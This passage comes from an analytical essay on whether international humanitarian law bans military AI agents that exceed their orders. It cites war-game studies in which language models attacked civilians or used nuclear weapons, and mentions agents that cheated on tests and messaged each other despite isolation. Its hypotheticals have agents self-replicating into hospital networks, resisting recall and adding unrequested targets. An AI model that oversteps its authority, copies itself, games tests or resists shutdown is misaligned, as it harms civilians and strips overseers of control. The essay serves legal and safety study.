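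Vaid's agents cheated on tests, which is very different from bombing the wrong building. The number of agents also puts some limit on their effects, as long as they cannot make or recruit others. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

### Simulated wars

Evidence from office and coding tasks could understate or overstate the risk in combat. A coding agent can usually undo a mistake, and nobody is trying to deceive it. But an army can give its agent a much narrower set of tools than an office assistant has. The studies closest to combat put language models in charge of imaginary countries.

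In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models' average score for accepted civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were older models without military training, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for armed forces would behave.

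In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, they chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
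|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

A rule of the game caused the accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear threats and posturing, not strikes.

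Neither study measures whether agents exceed their mission. Nuclear war was on Payne's list of permitted actions, so a model that chose it made terrible use of its authority but did not exceed it. His results are more useful as a warning about testing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have badly overestimated its restraint.

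### AI agents in military use now

Existing autonomous weapons, such as drones that recognise vehicles, mostly carry out a narrow task and do not plan their own campaigns. Armed forces have begun using language models in roles further removed from firing weapons. Drinkall's list of American programmes up to July 2025 includes Defense LLaMA, a version of Meta's model that suggests courses of action, and Thunderforge, a system of AI agents for war games and planning, with people overseeing the results. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract in June 2025 to develop agents for uses including "warfighting", and contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI the next month covered planning and targeting.

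None of these entries describes an agent with authority to fire. That is weak evidence about what armies are building, because of military secrecy, and contracts show what a government ordered rather than what its forces use. An agent can also contribute to an unlawful strike without controlling a weapon. If it adds buildings to a target list when its users never asked it to examine those buildings, the person who checks the list is the last safeguard.

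## Whether the ban reaches an agent that exceeds its mission

No court or government is known to have decided whether Article 51(4) prohibits an AI agent that exceeds its orders. The ICRC has argued that some unpredictable autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature, and other writers think military AI agents displace human judgement. Neither argument is specifically about an agent that pursues targets, resources or aims its users never authorised. The argument examined here extends the ICRC's reasoning to such an agent. This argument and the verdicts on four test cases are original analysis, except for views attributed to a named source.

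### Five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent is a means or method of warfare.
2. Its acts are attacks.
3. Nobody can limit the effects of its excess as IHL requires.
4. Those effects would therefore strike military targets and civilians without distinction.
5. The excess belongs to the agent's normal or expected use and is not a rare malfunction.

If all five premises are true, the agent is indiscriminate by nature and no army may use it in an attack. If the agent exceeds its mission only because of a rare malfunction, the ban does not cover it, but a commander who uses it in the wrong place may still carry out an indiscriminate attack.

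Whether an agent is a means of warfare depends mostly on its tools. A language model on a server is not a weapon by itself, but if an army lets it fly armed drones, the model and the drones together form one. The law can accommodate this because, as *The LLM Mirage* (2026) explains, IHL regulates weapons by their effects and use, whatever hardware they run on. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against treating AI as a single "weapon", since it usually consists of several networked systems. A reviewer would therefore have to examine each combination of model and tools. This is difficult if the agent can obtain new tools, because the weapon used in battle may differ from the one the reviewer approved.

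The agent's acts are attacks if they are acts of violence against the enemy. In the ICRC's view, each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target, it carries out an attack that began when a human activated the weapon. On this view, the commander who launches an agent is responsible for assessing every strike that may follow, including unwanted ones. The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ, but it would be strange to treat a strike that nobody ordered as an accident rather than an attack, because users could then escape the rules on attacks by giving up control.

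It is harder to show that nobody can limit the effects of an agent that exceeds its mission. External limits, such as a single warhead or a separate timer, work even on an unpredictable weapon, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in arguing that a capability "whose effects cannot be anticipated cannot be limited", whether or not civilians come to harm. The argument is stronger for an agent restrained only by its instructions. Telling an agent to stay in one district makes it less likely to leave, but doesn't limit what it can do if it leaves anyway. Even external limits fail if the agent can refuel, recruit other drones or copy itself to a computer that the timer does not control.

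Exceeding a mission is also different from failing to distinguish civilians from military targets. An agent may leave its assigned search area and still recognise tanks perfectly. The argument needs evidence that the agent also attacks civilian objects, or harms civilians while pursuing military targets. An agent that takes unauthorised steps towards an authorised goal may well harm civilians along the way, because civilian networks are often easier to break into than military ones.

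The premise about normal use depends on what counts as "expected" in the ICRC's phrase "normal or expected circumstances". An army can predict that some of its bomblets will be duds, even though it does not intend this. An army that has measured how often its agent exceeds orders can predict this too. The excess may also result from the way the agent pursues its goal rather than from a broken part. If the enemy blocks every permitted route to a target, an agent trained to complete its task may be more likely to try a forbidden one. Tests that leave a permitted route open could then understate how often the agent exceeds its mission in war.

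This premise almost always fails under the American any-use test, because a military can usually find some lawful use for an agent, such as fighting warships in open ocean with no civilians nearby. The five premises together can therefore show at most that an agent is unlawful under a normal-use test or a stricter one.

### Why a low rate does not settle the matter

An army might answer that its agent exceeds orders only once in 1,000 missions. The expected harm from such departures is:

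expected harm per mission = p × H

Here *p* is the chance of a departure and *H* is the average harm when one happens. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the agent is a drone whose only warhead can kill at most 20 people, the expected number of deaths from departures is at most 0.02 per mission, or 20 over 1,000 missions. A commander can weigh a number like that against the military gain.

Now suppose the agent can copy itself, and each copy makes an average of 1.2 more before someone removes it. The copies then multiply like a contagious disease with a reproduction number of 1.2.

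| Computers reached, on average | After 20 generations | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent escapes | 225 | 8,814 | about 338,000 |
| Per mission, if it escapes once in 1,000 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 338 |
| Per mission, if it escapes once in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 34 |

Making the agent ten times more reliable divides the expected number by ten, but copying reverses that reduction in about 13 generations, because 1.2¹³ is slightly more than 10. If each generation takes an hour, the improvement delays the same expected spread by about half a day. The number of computers in the world limits the growth, but that limit is too high to help a commander.

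This reasoning would condemn any weapon if it counted every imaginable catastrophe, since a stray shell might hit a chemical plant and poison a city. The law requires commanders to consider reasonably foreseeable harm, so the argument needs evidence that the agent is liable to exceed its orders and has the means to keep spreading or recruiting. If both are true and nothing outside the agent would stop it, a low rate of exceeding orders makes disaster unlikely, but the commander can't tell from that rate how much civilian harm to weigh.

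### Four cases

The table applies the five premises to four agents. Every verdict except the drone's assumes that the agent behaves as described often enough for its army to expect this behavior.

| Agent | Means or method of warfare? | Attack? | Effects nobody can limit? | Strikes without distinction? | Normal or expected use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone agent that strikes outside its area in 1 of 1,000 missions | Yes | Yes | No, if it has few weapons and a short range | Depends on who is nearby | Arguable |
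| Cyber agent that copies itself into civilian networks to finish its task | Yes, if its purpose is to do damage | Disputed unless it causes physical damage | Yes, if nothing outside it stops the copying | Yes, if the copies do damage | Yes |
| Planning agent that only advises commanders | Probably not | No | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes |
| Agent that acquires resources or resists recall but harms nobody | Yes, if it controls weapons | No | Its user loses control, but there is no harm | No | Yes |

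#### The drone agent

The drone is the closest to an ordinary weapon. After 693 missions, there is an even chance that it has struck outside its area at least once. But it stays inside its area far more reliably than an Orkan rocket hits a ministry, and its single warhead limits the harm each time it strikes outside. It is therefore not indiscriminate by nature, though a commander may have to choose a different weapon if there is a refugee camp just outside the area.

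A separate navigation unit could disable the warhead outside the permitted area. If that unit also fails once in 1,000 missions, and the two failures are independent, they will occur together only once in a million missions. The failures would not be independent if one false GPS signal could mislead both systems. Khachatryan, who writes on military AI and the law, would require systems to switch to a cautious mode, such as surveillance only, when conditions are uncertain.

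The conclusion could change if one agent controls 200 such drones and can redirect them all. A single departure from the mission could then kill up to 4,000 people. The effects would still be limited, but destroying a radar would hardly ever justify that much civilian harm if it were reasonably foreseeable.

#### The cyber agent

Suppose an army sends a cyber agent to disable an enemy's air-defence network. The agent needs more computing power to break a password, so it copies itself onto hospital computers and overloads them. This agent fits the five premises better than the other three do. Its designers cannot cite a fixed target check, as Stuxnet's could, to show that the copies will be harmless, because the agent chooses new actions on every computer.

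The argument still depends on what governments count as an attack. If the agent causes the radars to burn out, the operation is an attack under any definition, and foreseeable harm to patients counts as one of its effects. If the agent only wipes the radars' software, states that require physical damage may say there was no attack, in which case Article 51(4) would not apply. Copies that sit unnoticed on hospital computers without slowing them down would pass the effects test, although the agent's users would have little basis to promise that the copies will stay harmless.

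#### The planning agent

A planning agent has no weapon, but it can influence which people an army attacks. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on language models that combine battlefield data and help manage operations. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. According to Davidovic, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

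Davidovic's example is an order to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". An agent could divide this into smaller goals, such as watching the area and identifying threats, and rearrange them when a new aircraft appears. It could also task other sensors, decide when to consult a human, and use its memory of earlier engagements to reinterpret new data. Davidovic argues that the human who approves the result then no longer exercises meaningful judgement, because the agent has made the choices that best explain why one target was hit and not another. On this view, the use of some such agents in lethal operations cannot be justified under current or foreseeable conditions.

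One objection is that people already exercised their judgement when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic replies that this judgement is too remote from the outcome if the agent has since reworked its goals. A second objection is that humans can supervise the agent as it runs. Davidovic thinks they could follow so many rapid steps only with the help of another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the data.

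This argument is about human judgement, and Davidovic does not claim that the agents are indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC does not count a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. The ban on indiscriminate weapons therefore probably does not cover the planning agent, but officers who act on its advice must still comply with the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If they ask for a list of radars, for example, the agent might add 30 apartment blocks where it infers that the radar crews sleep. Officers who approve all 30 without checking have failed to verify their targets, and some of the attacks may not be directed at a specific military objective.

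Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot choose a faster method and then cite the time pressure as a reason for skipping precautions. It describes ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tried out in Estonia in 2025 and presented as cutting the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. If officers have so little time that they approve whatever appears on the screen, their approval is no longer a real decision, and there is a good case for treating the planning agent and the weapons it directs as one system.

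#### The agent that harms nobody

Article 51(4) covers only attacks, and an attack requires an act of violence. It therefore does not apply to a drone that ignores an order to return, circles for three more hours and lands without firing. Nor does it apply to an agent that takes over an unused military computer and does nothing harmful with it, even though the user has lost control in both cases.

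The drone's disobedience matters under other rules, because an attacker cannot meet the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack if the drone ignores the order. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons either to let users intervene and switch them off in time, or to have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that deactivates them. Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly urged negotiators to retain the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Once the drone has ignored one recall, its commander can foresee that it may do so again, perhaps when a school bus enters the area.

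### Does the law prohibit disobedience?

Article 51 protects civilians. It does not prohibit a machine from having ambitious goals or disobeying orders, so a ban on disobedience itself would require a new rule. An army might even want an agent to disobey some orders, such as an order to bomb a hospital. If every departure from a mission made a weapon unlawful, refusing that order would make the agent unlawful.

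The ICRC's 1956 draft offers only partial support for such a rule. It would have banned weapons whose harmful effects *could* escape control and endanger civilians. An armed drone that ignores a recall over a city comes close to that description even before it fires. An agent that quietly takes over an unused computer does not fit it unless doing so endangers civilians. The draft never became law, so although it shows how the ICRC once wanted to deal with loss of control, it does not establish how courts should read the Protocol.

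The mission-parameter clause in the Geneva negotiations is a better basis for restricting an agent that exceeds its mission, because it applies even if the agent causes no harm. It is less clear whether the clause covers resistance to recall. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey reads it as allowing self-protection within authorised limits. Under that reading, a drone would be allowed to dodge an enemy missile, but not to evade its own operator unless someone had authorised it to ignore recalls. The clause is only a recommendation, so an agent that breaches it has not necessarily broken international humanitarian law.

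Defenders of an agent can also argue that the targets it hit were lawful. Suppose an army sends an agent to destroy radars in one district, and the agent destroys a tank in the next district. The tank was a lawful target and no civilian died. Destroying it even helped the army, and there seems to be no reason for a rule that protects civilians to forbid it.

That defence works if every object the agent could foreseeably have struck was a lawful target and no attack would have caused excessive civilian harm. It is much weaker if nobody had assessed the second district and the agent happened to find a tank there. A fortunate outcome would not excuse the commander if it was foreseeable that the agent would exceed its mission. But this would be a failure of precaution in one attack, and would not prove that the agent is indiscriminate by nature.

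A further objection is that most of the evidence about AI agents comes from outside war. An agent that cheats in a coding test or breaks into a company's computers in peacetime does not breach Article 51(4), whatever other laws it breaks. But weapons reviews also take place in peacetime, and a reviewer should use that evidence to decide what to test, although evidence from an office assistant is a poor substitute for tests of the armed agent. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS went further, stating that countries should refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully.

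### The comparison with disobedient soldiers

Soldiers also exceed their orders, but infantry is not considered an indiscriminate weapon. A general who sends 1,000 patrols into a city can predict that some soldiers will steal, shoot without cause or go where they were told not to. The law still allows the general to use infantry, but it requires training and discipline, and it punishes soldiers who commit crimes. If an AI agent goes wrong less often than a soldier, it seems unreasonable to ban the agent while allowing the soldier, particularly if the ban leads to more civilian deaths.

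The main difference between a soldier and an AI agent is that the law imposes duties on the soldier. The legal scholar Dustin Lewis argues that current international law essentially presupposes that legal agents are humans, not machines. The December draft likewise places obligations under IHL on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A government that defends a strike by saying its agent disobeyed is therefore treating the agent as a soldier, although the agent has no legal duties and no court can try it. If the agent is part of a weapon, its disobedience is a property of that weapon, and the government has to account for it.

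Soldiers' mistakes are also easier to contain. A thousand soldiers have different training, experience and fears, so one soldier's decision to leave a patrol is usually weak evidence that the others will do the same. A thousand copies of an agent may run the same software and respond to the same unusual signal in the same way. A soldier also carries limited ammunition and cannot replicate. But these differences depend on the agent's design, since a single drone with one warhead has tighter limits than a soldier with a machine gun.

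An AI agent that exceeds its mission may be more like a military dog than a soldier. A dog acts on its training, sometimes ignores its handler and cannot stand trial, so the handler and the army answer for what it does. Dogs are not indiscriminate by nature, because their handlers can usually restrain them and one dog can injure only a few people. An AI agent that could copy itself and take over other armies' systems might not have those limits, so lawyers would probably take more interest in how often it disobeyed.

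The comparison with soldiers therefore shows that a chance of disobedience doesn't by itself make an agent unlawful, but it doesn't show that an agent is lawful when there is no practical limit on how far it could exceed its mission.

### Who answers for the agent's acts

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, has said that some participants want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in IHL, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. Whether a gap exists depends on whose responsibility is in question and what that person or state was required to foresee.

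#### The commander

A commander must assess the foreseeable effects before launching the agent, including the risk of error or malfunction. Failing to do so may breach the duty of precaution even if the commander never expected any harm. Criminal responsibility for a grave breach requires more, including knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. An officer who launches one drone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving its area knows that it will probably stay inside.

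For the general who orders 5,000 such missions, the chance of at least one departure is over 99%. But the general may not know which mission will go wrong or whom it will harm, and each officer can honestly expect an uneventful flight. A prosecutor could try to treat the campaign as one attack, but that would be difficult because the ICRC holds that even an attack considered "as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits. If the missions are divided among many officers, harm can therefore be nearly certain even though no individual had the knowledge required for a conviction.

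Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. That doctrine does not fit an AI agent because an agent cannot commit a crime. A commander who keeps using an agent after learning that it attacks hospitals may still be guilty of launching the later attacks, because they are much easier to foresee.

#### The state

A state can be responsible even if it did not share the commander's state of mind. It answers for its armed forces even when they disobey. Since a member of those forces launched the agent, the state cannot escape responsibility just by showing that the agent exceeded its mission. Whether the state broke the law depends on the rule. If nobody could limit the agent's effects, the wording of limb (c) suggests that a sincere belief that the agent was safe is no defence, although Sari would probably give that belief more weight.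 If the complaint is about precautions, the answer depends on what the army could feasibly have checked and prevented.

The December draft adds that states and individuals cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and that states must have ways to investigate incidents. This may be hard in practice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a military system may operate without communications, act faster than a commander can intervene, and work alongside allied forces' systems. If one state's agent takes control of an ally's drone and bombs a clinic, the obvious state to hold responsible is the one that launched the agent. The ally may also be responsible if it knew about the danger and left its drone unprotected.

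#### The developer

The company that trained the agent may know more than anyone in the army about how it exceeds its missions. But the rules on attacks apply mainly to the people and states that plan and carry them out. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) find that the Group's 2026 framework places few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They want stronger technical standards, and legal reviews that continue when a system changes materially.

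If a company conceals test results showing that its agent copies itself into civilian networks, an officer who relies on the company's assurances may not be able to foresee the harm. The company could face claims for breach of contract or negligence under national law. To convict its managers of helping to commit a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to show that they knew how the army would use the agent and knew that they were assisting a crime. The army would still have to explain why its weapons review did not find the problem.

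#### The person who sets the goal

Civilians can also launch cyber agents. They lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and under the ICRC's guidance, their part is generally direct only if their conduct causes the harm in one causal step. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this test fails when a civilian deploys a group of agents that design and carry out their own operations. By default, the civilian's role would count as indirect, like scientific research or making weapons, even though the civilian started the whole operation.

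The paper classifies such operations on a five-level scale and focuses on how specific a goal the person sets. It notes that existing technical governance tools do not record this. That information would also help investigators judge a military commander. An officer who orders an agent to "disable the radar at this address" can show that an attack on a telephone company went beyond the order. It is much harder to blame the agent if the order was to "weaken the enemy's air defences by any means", because that sets almost no limits for the agent to exceed.
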